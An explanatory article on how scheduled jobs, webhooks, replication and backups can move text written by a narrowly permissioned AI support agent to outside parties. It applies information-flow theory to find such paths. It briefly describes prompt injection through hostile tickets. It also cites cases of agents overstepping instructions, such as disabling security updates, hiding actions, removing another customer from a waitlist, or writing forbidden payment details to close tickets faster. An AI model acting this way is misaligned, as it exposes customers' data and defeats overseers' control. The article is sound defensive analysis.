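# How an organization's existing data flows can carry data out from narrowly permissioned AI agents

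## What an agent's permissions show and what they leave out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. It can, for example, look up an order in a database, add a note to a support ticket or file an expense claim. Organizations now give agents work that involves customer records and internal mail, and they usually try to keep that data inside by giving the agent no tool that could send it out. But most sizable organizations also run software that copies data between systems, on a schedule or in response to events, and some of those copies go to other companies. An agent that can write only inside the organization may therefore put text somewhere that this software later copies outside.

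### Agents, tools and accounts

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines AI agents as systems that can make decisions and act toward complex goals "with limited human supervision". An agent's model produces only text. An ordinary program around it supplies the goal and a list of tools, which are pieces of software the model may call by name. When the model writes a request for a tool, the program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next step. A single task can take many rounds of this.

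A permission is a rule in the system that holds the data, setting what an account may do, such as read customer records or change them. An agent needs an account, and often gets a service account, which Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes as an account that typically belongs to an application rather than a person. An application that signs in this way can reach everything the account can, including through permissions that someone forgot to remove. Other agents run under their user's account. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn in *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on agent identity, that such an agent can impersonate its user and act with the user's full access.

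Before an agent goes into service, a careful organization reviews the agent's permissions. The review follows the principle of least privilege, which means an account should have only the access its task requires. The reviewer checks each tool and removes whatever the agent doesn't need. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks for applications built on language models, gives the example of a tool that summarizes a mailbox, which needs to read email but should have no function for sending or deleting it. The reviewer then checks whether the service account allows more than the tools use, and whether the network lets the agent's program open connections to the internet. If the reviewer finds no way to send data out through any of these, they record that the agent cannot send data out.

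A review of an agent's permissions can correctly show what the agent itself is able to do, and it is worth doing. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes strict least privilege a central recommendation. But a permission governs what one account may do in one system and doesn't control where the data goes afterwards.

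Security engineers have long treated where data goes next as a separate matter, which they call information flow control. In NIST's general catalogue of security controls, flow control concerns where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information" (quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings*). The control statement, in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers movement within a system and between connected systems. An organization that follows the catalogue therefore needs to know both what an agent can access and where that information can travel, and a permission review covers only access.

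Guidance written for agents has so far covered their permissions more than where existing processes carry the data they write. Booth and colleagues list the tracking of data flows among their areas of interest, but they mean the origin of prompts and input data. The Australian Signals Directorate comes closer. In an appendix it advises owners to use only components they fully understand, including any outside effects and any "processes that it may trigger", and elsewhere it recommends studying how components interact instead of inspecting each alone. Even the appendix wording fits a nightly copying job only loosely, since the job runs on a schedule whether or not an agent has written anything.

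### Copies that nobody sends by hand

A data flow is any standing arrangement that copies data from one place to another or makes it readable there. A flow is outbound when its destination lies outside the organization's control.

A scheduled job is a program that runs at set times, such as 2 a.m. every night. Typical jobs copy the day's records from one database to another or prepare a file for another company to collect.

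A webhook is a message that one service automatically sends to an address on another whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a change to a ticket. The message usually includes details of the event so that the receiving service can display them or act on them.

A notification rule specifies whom a system should alert about an event, and how. Many alerts include some of the text that triggered them, and the recipients can include people outside the organization.

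A backup is a spare copy of data that an organization can restore after a fault, a deletion or an attack. Many organizations keep at least one backup off site, often with a storage company.

Organizations have so many of these data flows because each one solves somebody's problem, and one person can often set it up in an afternoon. The finance team wants last month's figures in its own reports, a support manager wants to see urgent tickets in chat, and an insurer wants proof of off-site backups. People hesitate to remove a flow later because nobody is sure what would break. The accounts that such jobs often run under provide some indirect evidence of this buildup. Google Cloud creates certain service accounts automatically when a customer turns on a service. It warns customers that they might lose track of which account serves which purpose, and advises them to find and disable the unused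 ones. This is a vendor's advice, not a count of forgotten accounts, but an organization that has forgotten what an account is for has probably also forgotten the job that uses it.

Each data flow has its own permissions. A nightly job may have permission to read every ticket and write to a second database, but that permission appears in the job's settings, where someone reviewing the agent has no reason to look. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a related pattern, the "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions manipulates an agent with many into acting for them. A copying job doesn't need to be manipulated, because its owner has already set it up to copy whatever text it finds.

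### A support agent with nothing to send with

A hypothetical company runs an AI agent on its customer support desk. The agent can read customers' tickets, look up customer records, and write notes on tickets for the human staff. It has no email tool, no web access, and no other tool that sends anything outside the company.

The company had several data flows in place before it deployed the agent. A nightly job copies the tickets into a data warehouse, a large database the company keeps for analysis. A weekly job sends an extract from the warehouse to an analytics vendor. A webhook posts ticket updates to a chat channel that has a contractor as a guest. The company also sends backups of its systems to an outside storage company.

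Each of these arrangements seems reasonable. The vendor has a contract, the contractor helps with difficult tickets, and off-site backups are good practice. A reviewer who examines the agent will find two kinds of read access and one kind of write access, and will approve it because the task requires all three. But the agent's notes become part of tickets, which are then shared or copied elsewhere. How far a sentence from a customer record spreads depends on details that the agent's permissions don't include, such as which columns are in the weekly extract.

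The Australian Signals Directorate also describes a support-desk agent, which sorts tickets and retrieves account information. In its scenario, the organization adds an outside scheduling component with overly broad access, and an attacker who compromises that component gains access to billing and refunds. Tighter permissions would have prevented much of the damage. In the invented company, by contrast, nobody has broken into anything, and the agent already has the narrowest permissions that let it do its work.

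### Mistake, injection and disobedience

Exfiltration is the movement of data to an outsider who is not entitled to it, whether by theft or by accident. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any unauthorized transfer of sensitive data from one context to another, including unintended disclosure, and notes that it can happen without an attacker.

An agent can put data on an outbound path through an ordinary mistake. The support agent summarizes a billing complaint and copies the customer's bank account number from the record into the note because it looks relevant. This may do no harm inside the ticket system, where the staff who read the note may be entitled to see the number. Du and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts an email to a man's manager and mentions that he is talking to other companies about a job. They attribute such mistakes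 to a poor understanding of which information suits which audience. The support agent knows less about its audience than that assistant does, because an email names its recipient, but nothing on a ticket shows that a vendor and a contractor will eventually read it.

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), by the developer who coined the term, traces the weakness to the way models take in text. The operator's instructions and a stranger's message arrive as a single sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. A hostile customer could therefore write a ticket that leads the agent to put other people's data into a note. To profit from this, the attacker would also need to read the data where it comes out, for example through the contractor's chat account. An indirect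 path is therefore less convenient for a thief than an agent with an email tool.

Defences against injection have also improved. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models working as coding agents in "auto mode", where software handles many of the approvals users would otherwise give. He wanted more independent confirmation before calling the problem solved. The results may not apply to a support desk, and even a model that resisted every injection could still paste a bank account number into the wrong field.

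An agent may also act against its instructions with no outsider involved. Suppose the company has forbidden payment details in notes, but the agent writes them there anyway because the ticket will close faster. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of agents that reach a goal by a route their designers would have rejected, such as switching off security updates to keep a server running without a restart, and of systems that hide what they have done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) reports a minor real case in which an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list. Such behaviour is not sharply distinct from a mistake, and the directorate puts misread intentions and deliberate-looking shortcuts under one heading.

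The nightly job copies a note containing a bank account number regardless of how the number got there. coky-t's *LLM06:2025 過剰なエージェンシー (Excessive Agency)*, a Japanese translation of OWASP's entry, treats harmful agent actions in general the same way. It describes the weakness as the agent's ability to do damage, whatever made the model go wrong. The cause does affect how often data gets onto the path and which data it is, since only a thief picks out valuable data. But a defence aimed at one cause leaves the path open to the others.

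### What counts as external communication

The best-known quick test for an agent's exposure to data theft is what Willison named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. When an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content it reads, and the agent can follow it by fetching private data and sending it out. Removing any one of them stops that particular attack. Willison considers external communication usually the easiest to remove, and in June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outbound network requests by fixed rules and doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

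The support agent has the first two. It reads customer records, and anyone can open a ticket. Whether it has the third, external communication, depends on how broadly the term is defined. If it means having a tool that sends data out, the agent doesn't have it. In that case, a block like Lockdown Mode would add nothing, because the agent makes no outbound requests to block, and the weekly transfer to the vendor starts from a different machine under a different account.

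Willison's examples suggest a wider reading. He calls the possible channels "almost limitless" and includes links that the agent displays, which send a request only when a person clicks. In May 2026 he described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user's inbox without approval. Such a message looks internal, but it could contain images stored on an outside server, and data could leave when the user opened it. In both examples the agent only writes the content, and a person's later action sends the data out. With a copying job, the delay is longer and nobody has to click.

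Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a rule for developers that builds on the trifecta, widens the third condition to cover any agent that "can change state or communicate externally". Under the rule, until models can reliably detect injections, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session, or work under supervision such as human approval. Writing a ticket note changes state, so the support agent has all three and would need supervision. This is the safer answer, but it comes from treating every write alike, whether the field stays where it is or goes to a vendor each week. The meaning of "state" is also unclear. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post, asks whether it includes an agent's private working notes or only changes to other systems, which matters if a backup collects those notes too.

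Human approval offers weak protection here. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers were asked, partway through a session, to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. A note on an internal ticket doesn't look dangerous, and the approver would see a reason to refuse it only if they knew about the warehouse, the extract and the guest in the chat channel.

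GitLab makes software that hosts code and tracks issues, and its documentation page *Security threats in agentic systems* uses a different version of the trifecta. The third element is action without human approval, but the page's product comparison has a row for external communication, which includes writes to GitLab's own service. GitLab considers the trifecta broken for agents that run in its isolated environment, where the sandbox blocks outside traffic and writes can reach only one group of projects. That holds as long as nothing copies data out of the group. A webhook on one of those projects would be enough to make that conclusion false, even with no change to the agent or its sandbox.

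It is therefore sensible for a defender to count a write as external communication whenever some data flow leads from that place to the outside. Such a flow can also disclose data without an attack. The trifecta is a test for attacks, so it includes exposure to untrusted content, and Meta cautions that satisfying its own rule is not enough to protect against an agent's mistakes. A mistaken disclosure requires only private data and a place to write that something else copies out. If the company let its support agent read only tickets from trusted staff, the agent would pass the trifecta test, but the bank account number could still go to the vendor at the end of the week.

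## How information-flow analysis finds indirect paths

A defender has to follow chains of data flows to find out whether the support agent's notes can reach someone outside the company. Computer scientists have worked on versions of this problem since the early 1970s. Their methods require little more than a list of who can read and write what, so they suit a company with a support agent and a nightly copying job.

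### The confinement problem

A customer who gives private data to someone else's program wants to be sure the program won't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson (1973) named this the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He assumed that the system already stopped the program from opening any file the customer had not granted. Wrong results would give the customer evidence that the program had done its work badly, but a leak would generally leave no sign.

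Lampson listed ways a program might leak data and sorted them into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is any storage that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, whether soon afterwards or much later. For example, the program could write to a file in its owner's directory for the owner to collect later. A legitimate channel is an output the program needs for its normal work, such as the bill it sends for its services. A covert channel is one not intended for passing information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

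The support agent's ticket note is a storage channel in this sense. The agent writes it in the afternoon and the nightly job reads it at 2 a.m.

Total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, would certainly prevent leaks. Lampson rejected it as quite impractical, because a program has to call the operating system to do almost anything, and even harmless-looking calls can carry information. Similarly, the company could prevent leaks by cutting the support agent off from the ticket system, but then the agent could not answer tickets.

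Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, which he called transitivity: any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help another program leak it. The rule then applies to whatever the called program calls. When the agent adds a note and the ticket system fires a webhook in response, the company has to trust or confine the software that delivers the message, and then the chat service that receives it.

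Read literally, this rule doesn't cover the nightly job, because Lampson defined a call as a transfer of control that the confined program causes, and the agent doesn't cause the job to run. He left such cases to the supervisor, the core of the operating system, which handles every file on the machine and can therefore control who reads what a confined program has written. He thought the techniques for this were fairly straightforward and the main difficulty was identifying all the kinds of storage. He also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He was writing about one computer with one supervisor, whereas a company that keeps its tickets, data warehouse and chat with different providers has no single system that handles every read and write.

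Lampson suggested masking legitimate channels, which means the customer determines in advance what the program may put into them. He compared it to a purchase order, in which the customer states what the bill will say and the service can accept or refuse the work. A company can mask a notification by fixing its wording ("Ticket 4127 has a new note") so that it can't include any text from the agent.

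### Permission to read and receipt of a copy

By the late 1970s researchers had exact models of how permissions spread through a computer system. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, pointed out that even when these models showed that a user could not gain permission to read a file, the user might still get the information in it. They called it *de jure* acquisition when a user gains authority to read the data and uses it, and *de facto* acquisition when the user gets the information, usually with other people's help and without necessarily gaining that authority.

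In the paper's example, two users, Baker and Charlie, share a mailbox file. Baker cannot read Charlie's private file, but he can ask Charlie to copy it into the mailbox and then read the copy, without any change to his own permissions. In a second version, a third user, Abel, gains permission to read the mailbox. Charlie may copy the file there believing that only Baker will see it, but Abel reads it too. An agent is in Charlie's position when it adds a note for the support staff without knowing about the guest in the chat channel.

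Bishop and Snyder noticed that later changes to an original don't automatically reach its copies. This is a problem for defenders because a bank account number deleted from a ticket in the morning stays in the previous night's copy unless the copying job also carries over deletions.

To find all such transfers, they drew a graph with two types of point. Active points stand for users and running programs, and passive points stand for files and other stores. An arrow from x to y marked r means x may read y, and one marked w means x may write to y. They then gave four rules for adding dashed arrows. A dashed arrow from x to z, written here as x ⇢ z, means information in z can reach x, whatever x's own permissions are.

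The "post" rule describes the mailbox. If x can read a store y, and z can write to y, then z's information can reach x. The "pass" rule describes a go-between. If y can read z and can also write to x, then z's information can reach x through y. In symbols:

- **post:** x –r→ y ←w– z gives x ⇢ z, where x and z are active
- **pass:** x ←w– y –r→ z gives x ⇢ z, where y is active

A job that synchronizes two systems is a case of "pass". Here y is the nightly job, z is the ticket system and x is the data warehouse. The job may read tickets and write to the warehouse, so the rule adds a dashed arrow from the warehouse to the tickets. The warehouse needs no permission of its own for this, and the rule doesn't involve the agent.

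The remaining rules cover a chain of two reads ("spy") and a chain of two writes ("find"). An analyst can apply all four repeatedly, treating dashed arrows like solid ones, until nothing new appears. Bishop and Snyder proved that this process connects two points exactly when a certain kind of path already lies between them. Starting from the receiver, every step of the path must either follow a read arrow forwards or follow a write arrow backwards, and whoever does the reading or writing must be active. For the analytics vendor and the company's customer records, the path is:

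vendor –r→ delivered file ←w– weekly job –r→ warehouse ←w– nightly job –r→ tickets ←w– agent –r→ customer records

Every step meets the condition, so the contents of the customer records can reach the vendor, even though the vendor has permission to read only the file the company delivers. The condition also implies that two adjacent passive stores block a path, because neither can copy data into the other. A person or program therefore has to copy the data between the ticket system and the warehouse, and defenders need to look for that person or program.

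An ordinary search can test for such a path in linear time, which means that a graph with twice as many points and arrows takes about twice as long to test. For access-control systems in general, whether a right can ever leak to a given user is undecidable, so no procedure can answer the question correctly in every case. Bishop and Snyder's model avoids this problem by limiting how permissions can change. The test still runs in linear time when users can hand permissions to one another, so it can also cover paths that would open only after, say, a support manager invited another guest to the chat channel.

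This fast analysis assumes that everyone who could help move the data does so. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) states that if a transfer is possible, the analysis assumes it has happened. Bishop and Snyder thought this prudent but perhaps not very realistic. They suggested counting how many parties would have to cooperate, because a large conspiracy is harder to recruit than a small one. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) worked out how many actors are necessary and sufficient for a transfer and used the result to shorten a list of suspects after a theft. *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (Frank and Bishop, 1996) attached costs to the rules so that an analyst could list the lowest-cost flows first.

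These refinements suit people better than scheduled jobs. Charlie may refuse to copy his file, and a plan that needs five people to cooperate will probably fail, but a path through three scheduled jobs works about as reliably as a path through one. The assumption of full cooperation is therefore close to the truth for standing data flows. The main uncertainties are whether the agent will write anything sensitive and whether each job copies the part of the ticket that contains it.

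### The support agent's flow graph

For most purposes a defender can use a simpler drawing, the flow graph. Its points are places and people, and each data flow is an arrow in the direction the data moves. (Bishop and Snyder's dashed arrows point the other way, from the receiver to the source.) The job that copies the data is part of the arrow and has no point of its own. A place is reachable from another if a chain of arrows leads from the second to the first. The transitive closure is the graph with a direct arrow added for every pair of points that a chain of arrows connects. The textbook *Access Control Systems* describes information flow in Bishop and Snyder's type of model as a generalization of the standard transitive closure problem.

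The hypothetical company from the previous section has eight places and people and ten arrows, if its backups cover the customer records, the tickets and the warehouse:

| From | To | What moves the data |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Agent | The agent looks up a customer |
| Tickets | Agent | The agent reads a ticket |
| Agent | Tickets | The agent writes a note |
| Tickets | Warehouse | Nightly job |
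| Warehouse | Analytics vendor | Weekly extract |
| Tickets | Chat channel | Webhook |
| Chat channel | Contractor | Guest access |
| Customer records | Storage company | Backup |
| Tickets | Storage company | Backup |
| Warehouse | Storage company | Backup |

A permission review covers the three arrows that touch the agent. Only one leads away from the agent, and it ends at the tickets, inside the company, so the reviewer correctly finds no outside destination.

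To compute the closure, the search starts at the agent and marks the tickets. From the tickets it follows every outgoing arrow and marks the warehouse, the chat channel and the storage company. It ignores the arrow back to the agent because it has already visited the agent. From the warehouse it marks the analytics vendor, and from the chat channel it marks the contractor. The storage company, the vendor and the contractor have no outgoing arrows, so the search ends. The agent's text can reach six places, and those three are outside the company.

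If the analyst repeats the search from every point, it finds 22 connections, including the ten direct ones. With the agent in the graph, the customer records can reach all three outside parties. If the analyst deletes the agent and searches again, the records can reach only the storage company, which receives them in the backups anyway. So the agent has connected the customer records to the vendor and the contractor, even though nobody gave either of them new access or changed a job.

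*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) applies the same idea to groups of agents. It links one agent to another when the first can write to a resource the second can read, or when the two can communicate directly, provided the link also passes a severity threshold. It then treats everything the linked agents can do as part of the first agent's effective reach. Every node in the graph is an agent, so the nightly job would appear only if the analyst entered it as one.

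*FAVA* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' actions, enforces policies based on reachability. For example, a policy can forbid a network transmission if secret data can reach it. The system is provably sound for the graph it receives, but the proof doesn't cover whether that graph is complete. If the graph omits a data flow, the system can miss paths that depend on it.

### Labels for what may flow where

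Reachability shows where data can go, but the vendor is entitled to some of that data. The vendor analyses support tickets under a contract with the company, so an alarm about every ticket that reaches it would be useless. The analyst also needs to know what data each recipient is allowed to have.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes a model in which every store has a label and a relation between labels defines which flows the policy permits. One of its examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. A label can be any subset of these three properties, so there are eight possible labels, from the empty set to all three together. Information may move from one store to another only if the destination's label includes every property in the source's label. For example, data can move from a store labelled {medical} to one labelled {medical,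 financial}, but not the reverse.

Labels ordered in this way form a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a smallest label that covers both. When a program combines data from two sources, the result takes this covering label, so a report that draws on a medical file and a financial file gets {medical, financial}. Denning pointed out that a combination can also have a stricter rule than its parts. For example, a database can have separate rules for names, salaries, and names paired with salaries. A simpler lattice has only two labels, "public" and "secret". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses both this two-level lattice and labels based on sets of users to track data inside AI agents.

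Denning required the relation to be transitive, meaning that if data may move from A to B and from B to C, it may also move from A to C. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on moving data from A to C by sending it through B. As a result, if each flow obeys the labels, every sequence of flows does too, and nobody has to examine whole paths.

Suppose the company uses two properties, "contact" and "payment". The customer records carry {contact, payment}, and the vendor's contract covers only {contact}. Data can travel from the records through the agent, the tickets and the warehouse to the vendor. If every arrow on that path were permitted, the vendor's label would have to include payment. It doesn't, so at least one arrow violates the policy. If the tickets carry {contact}, the violation is the agent's note. The company could remove that violation by relabelling the tickets as {contact,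 payment}, but then the nightly job would violate the policy. If it relabelled the warehouse too, the weekly extract would violate the policy, and the company can't relabel the vendor without changing the contract. The analyst could have learned from closure that the vendor is reachable, but the labels also identify the arrow where somebody has to act.

A store's label can be fixed or change with its contents. With a fixed label, the ticket system would reject a note containing payment data. With a changing label, it would accept the note and relabel the ticket as payment data, and the next job would have to treat it that way. Denning thought a system with only changing labels would be impractical, because a user without clearance could gain it by reading top secret files. In practice, the labels of outside recipients have to be fixed.

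This analysis is harder to apply in a company than on paper for two reasons. First, the agent reads whole customer records, so under the covering rule everything it writes afterwards counts as payment data, even a sentence like "Thank you for your patience" that contains none. Researchers have worked on more precise tracking inside agents for this reason. Second, a label protects data only as long as it stays attached. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) values the models of Denning's generation for the insight that data carries its restrictions forward, and describes how current systems lose those restrictions. For example, a policy that allows one summary to go to Alice becomes a credential that allows sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. Each component verifies something, but none of them enforces the original restriction. A nightly job that copies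 a note's text without its label also loses the restriction.

### Noninterference and approved release

Denning's model requires someone to know and label every flow. Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in the 1980s, instead defines security by what an observer can see. Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

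The formal version compares two runs of the system. Let α be any sequence of actions, and let purge(α, v) be the same sequence without the actions of everyone who must not interfere with v. The system is secure if, for every α and every v,

what v sees after α = what v sees after purge(α, v).

For the support agent, the test would compare a week at the company with the same week rerun without any of the agent's actions. If the vendor's extract is identical both times, the agent has not interfered with the vendor. This test is very strict. If the extract leaves out the text of notes but includes the number of notes on each ticket, the agent's notes change that number and the test fails, even though no bank account number has reached the vendor. The extracts must also match for every possible week, so a company can't pass by comparing a few files. It has to prove from how the system works that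 they would always match.

Organizations also want some information to get out in a controlled way, and ordinary noninterference can't express this. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Messages arrive on a "red" side in readable form and leave from a "black" side. The body of each message must pass through an encryption unit, while the header takes a separate bypass because the network needs to read it. Since information has to get from red to black, a policy that forbids red from interfering with black would stop the device from working, but a policy that allows it would also let message bodies cross unencrypted.

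Rushby solves this by letting the policy be intransitive. Red may influence the encryption unit and the bypass, and each of those may influence black, but red may not influence black directly. He uses Haigh and Young's definition, which changes what the purge removes. The purge keeps an action by red if a later action by an approved go-between could have carried its effect to black, and removes it otherwise. Rushby proved conditions under which a system satisfies this definition and checked the proof by machine. He also showed that the new definition is equivalent to the old one when a policy is transitive.

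Suppose the company puts a redactor, a program that removes payment details, between the warehouse and the vendor. The policy allows the warehouse to influence the redactor and the redactor to influence the vendor, but it doesn't allow the warehouse to influence the vendor directly. Once the nightly job has copied the agent's note and the redactor has processed the copy, the policy allows the note to affect what the vendor receives. Any file the vendor receives before then must be exactly what it would have been if the agent had written nothing.

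A defender can do a rough version of this check by deleting the redactor from the flow graph and searching again. If the vendor is now unreachable, every recorded path to it went through the redactor. In this example, the vendor becomes unreachable, but the contractor and the storage company remain reachable and unprotected because their copies never pass through the redactor.

This check covers only the route the data takes, not whether the redactor works. Rushby likewise treats specifying what the encryption device's encryption unit and bypass must do as a separate problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026), a theoretical work on information flow in agents, argues that usable systems often relax their guarantee by design and that reviewers have to scrutinize this relaxation. For the company, that means testing the redactor on real notes, because one that reliably recognizes card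 numbers may still let through a sentence about a customer's illness.

### Where closure overstates the risk

Closure on a graph of whole systems assumes that everything in one system can move along every arrow that leaves it. Real jobs usually copy only some of the data. Suppose the company's weekly extract contains only the ticket number, product, date opened and date closed. The agent can write only notes, which the extract leaves out, so the path that closure found from the agent to the vendor is a false alarm.

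The analyst can correct this by dividing each place into fields. The tickets and the warehouse each become two points, "notes" and "other fields". The agent's arrow now leads to the ticket notes. The nightly job copies notes to notes and other fields to other fields, and the weekly extract starts from the other fields in the warehouse. A new search from the agent still finds the contractor and the storage company, but no longer finds the vendor.

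That result holds only if no field was computed from another. If the warehouse scans the notes to fill in a "payment dispute" column, and the extract includes that column, the analyst has to draw an arrow from the notes to the column, which makes the vendor reachable again. The vendor would learn only one yes-or-no fact about each ticket. Denning called a flow implicit when one value influences another by determining whether a step runs, rather than by being copied. She showed that such a flow can occur even when the program skips that step, because the absence of a change also reveals information.

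Other jobs select records by a condition. If the webhook fires only for urgent tickets, the analyst can label the arrow "urgent" and ask how often the agent handles those. Conditions can also conflict along a path. If the nightly job copied only business customers' tickets and a later job sent out only private customers' tickets, no ticket would go through both. Plain closure would still include the path. To rule it out, the analyst has to check whether any ticket could satisfy all the conditions at once. *FAVA* uses a solver for this, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Solvers handle many such problems quickly, but without the guarantee of linear time.

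Some conditions also aren't conclusive by themselves. If the company encrypts its backups and keeps the key, the storage company holds the data but can't read it. That seems a good reason to rank the storage company below the contractor, unless the key ends up in the same backup.

The larger burden of refinement is human work. If a ticket system with 40 fields feeds a warehouse, a field-by-field graph has 80 points and at least 40 arrows, where the simple graph had two points and one arrow. Someone has to read the job's settings to draw the arrows, and read them again whenever the job's owner adds a column. A wrong condition is also more dangerous than no condition, because it removes a real path from the graph. If an analyst believes the extract has four columns, but a colleague added the notes last month, the analyst will wrongly report that the vendor is safe.

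Parisel's severity threshold is an easier way to shorten the list. Each link gets a score based on how far apart the two agents' permissions lie in the organization's structure, with extra weight for sensitive resources, and a security officer chooses the cut-off. Parisel says explicitly that the score is not evidence of an actual data flow, so a low-scoring link isn't necessarily harmless. Raising the threshold can hide a link that carries customer data every day.

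It makes sense to run the plain closure first, since it takes almost no effort once the graph exists, and then to examine only the arrows that could change the answer. The vendor in this example has one incoming arrow, so an analyst can settle its case in a few minutes by reading the list of columns in the weekly job's settings, without dividing any other system into fields. The contractor's case takes longer because the analyst has to find out what the webhook puts into its messages and who can invite guests to the channel.

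## Scheduled jobs and backups

The settings of almost any scheduled job show what starts it, which account it runs under, what data it selects and where it puts the result. The destination's settings usually determine who can read the result.

### The parts of a job

Snowflake, a company that sells data warehouses, calls its scheduled jobs tasks. According to its *Introduction to tasks*, a task can start at set times or when new data arrives. Its examples range from every ten seconds to once a week. If new data triggered the nightly job instead, each note from the agent would start it, even though the agent has no permission to run jobs.

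By default, a Snowflake task runs as a system service, an account that belongs to no person and that nobody can log in to. The task has the privileges of the role (a named set of permissions) that owns it. Snowflake separates tasks from people so that a job keeps running after the person who created it leaves or loses access. This is convenient for a monthly finance report, but forgotten jobs keep running too. Google Cloud's *Scheduling queries* describes a similar option for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, where a job can run under a service account with its own credentials.

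A job's query either names specific columns or selects all of them. When a BigQuery job appends its results to an existing table, BigQuery accepts new columns automatically. Suppose the nightly query selects every column of the tickets, and the company adds an "agent notes" column on the day it deploys the agent. The next run will copy that column too, even though nobody has edited the job.

BigQuery requires a scheduled query and its destination table to be in the same project, which is Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources, but the query can read tables from other projects. If the company lets the vendor's account read the warehouse, the vendor can schedule a query in its own project and collect the results there. Data would then flow out of the company without the company running any outbound job, and the vendor would decide who could read the copy.

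### Whose permissions count

At 3 p.m. on a Monday, the support agent adds a note to a ticket that contains a customer's bank account number. The ticket system confirms that the agent's account may add notes. At 2 a.m., the nightly job copies the ticket to the warehouse. The ticket system confirms that the job's account may read tickets, and the warehouse confirms that the same account may write there. No system checks whether the agent may write to the warehouse, because the agent never tries to.

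If the company disabled the agent's account at midnight, the job would still copy the note two hours later. The company could keep the note in the ticket system by taking away the job's right to run, which would leave the agent's permissions unchanged. In Snowflake, an administrator can do this by revoking one privilege from the role that owns the task, which prevents all later runs of the task.

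This is a reason to apply least privilege to scheduled jobs. Tenable's configuration check *Ensure that Snowflake tasks are not owned by the ACCOUNTADMIN or SECURITYADMIN* recommends giving each task a custom role with only the privileges it needs. A narrow role would keep the nightly job out of the payroll tables, but if the job exists to copy tickets with their notes, its role must still let it read the agent's notes.

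More people may soon be able to create such jobs. In August 2026 Snowflake planned to give every role, by default, the privilege to run scheduled agent tasks through its CoWork Automations feature. Administrators can revoke the privilege.

### Replication, exports and snapshots

Replication keeps a second database up to date by sending it each change made in the first. Companies use it, for example, to run heavy reports without slowing down the main system. In PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, the source database offers a "publication", a chosen set of tables, and other databases subscribe to it. A publication can leave out particular rows or columns.

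According to PostgreSQL's *Security*, however, publications have no privileges, so any subscriber that can connect to the database can use any publication in it. Leaving the ticket notes out of one publication doesn't protect them if another includes them. The source database also checks the subscriber's privileges only once, when the replication connection opens, so a connection opened before an administrator revokes the subscriber's right to read tickets may keep delivering them afterward.

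With a vendor extract, a job writes a file that the company delivers or the vendor collects. From then on, access depends on the vendor's accounts. The vendor may have its own nightly jobs, backups and subcontractors, which the company usually can't add to its flow graph because it doesn't know about them. The security researcher Hunt described how the outsourcing company Capgemini exposed data from the recruitment firm Michael Page in a public database backup. One file contained more than 780,000 email addresses, and the data included candidates' cover letters, which are free text like an agent's notes.

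A snapshot is a copy of a whole database at one moment, which a cloud provider can turn back into a working database. Backup systems often take snapshots on a schedule. A single sharing setting can let a snapshot's data leave the organization. AWS's *Sharing public snapshots for Amazon RDS* explains that an AWS customer can make an unencrypted manual snapshot public. Any other customer can then start a database from it or make a copy, which that customer owns. The original owner can later make the snapshot private again, but this doesn't remove existing copies.

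### Access rules that stay behind

PostgreSQL can limit which rows of a table each user sees. A company might use this "row security" to show each support team only its own customers' tickets. According to its manual page, PostgreSQL's standard export tool, *pg_dump*, turns row security off by default so that it exports all the data. If the account running it isn't allowed to bypass the rules, the export fails with an error. An option makes it export only the rows that the account may see. The default is reasonable, since a company that restored a backup with missing rows would lose those tickets.

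A database export normally includes the access rules, but only as commands that take effect when someone restores the database. They don't restrict who can read the file, so anyone who can open an unencrypted export can read every row in it.

A restored database may still lack some of the original's protection. pg_dump exports one database at a time and leaves out roles, which all the databases on a server share. A rule that lets the Leeds team's role read certain tickets may therefore refer to a role that doesn't exist on the new server. Lane (2025) announced an option that leaves out these row rules in *pg_dump, pg_dumpall, pg_restore*.

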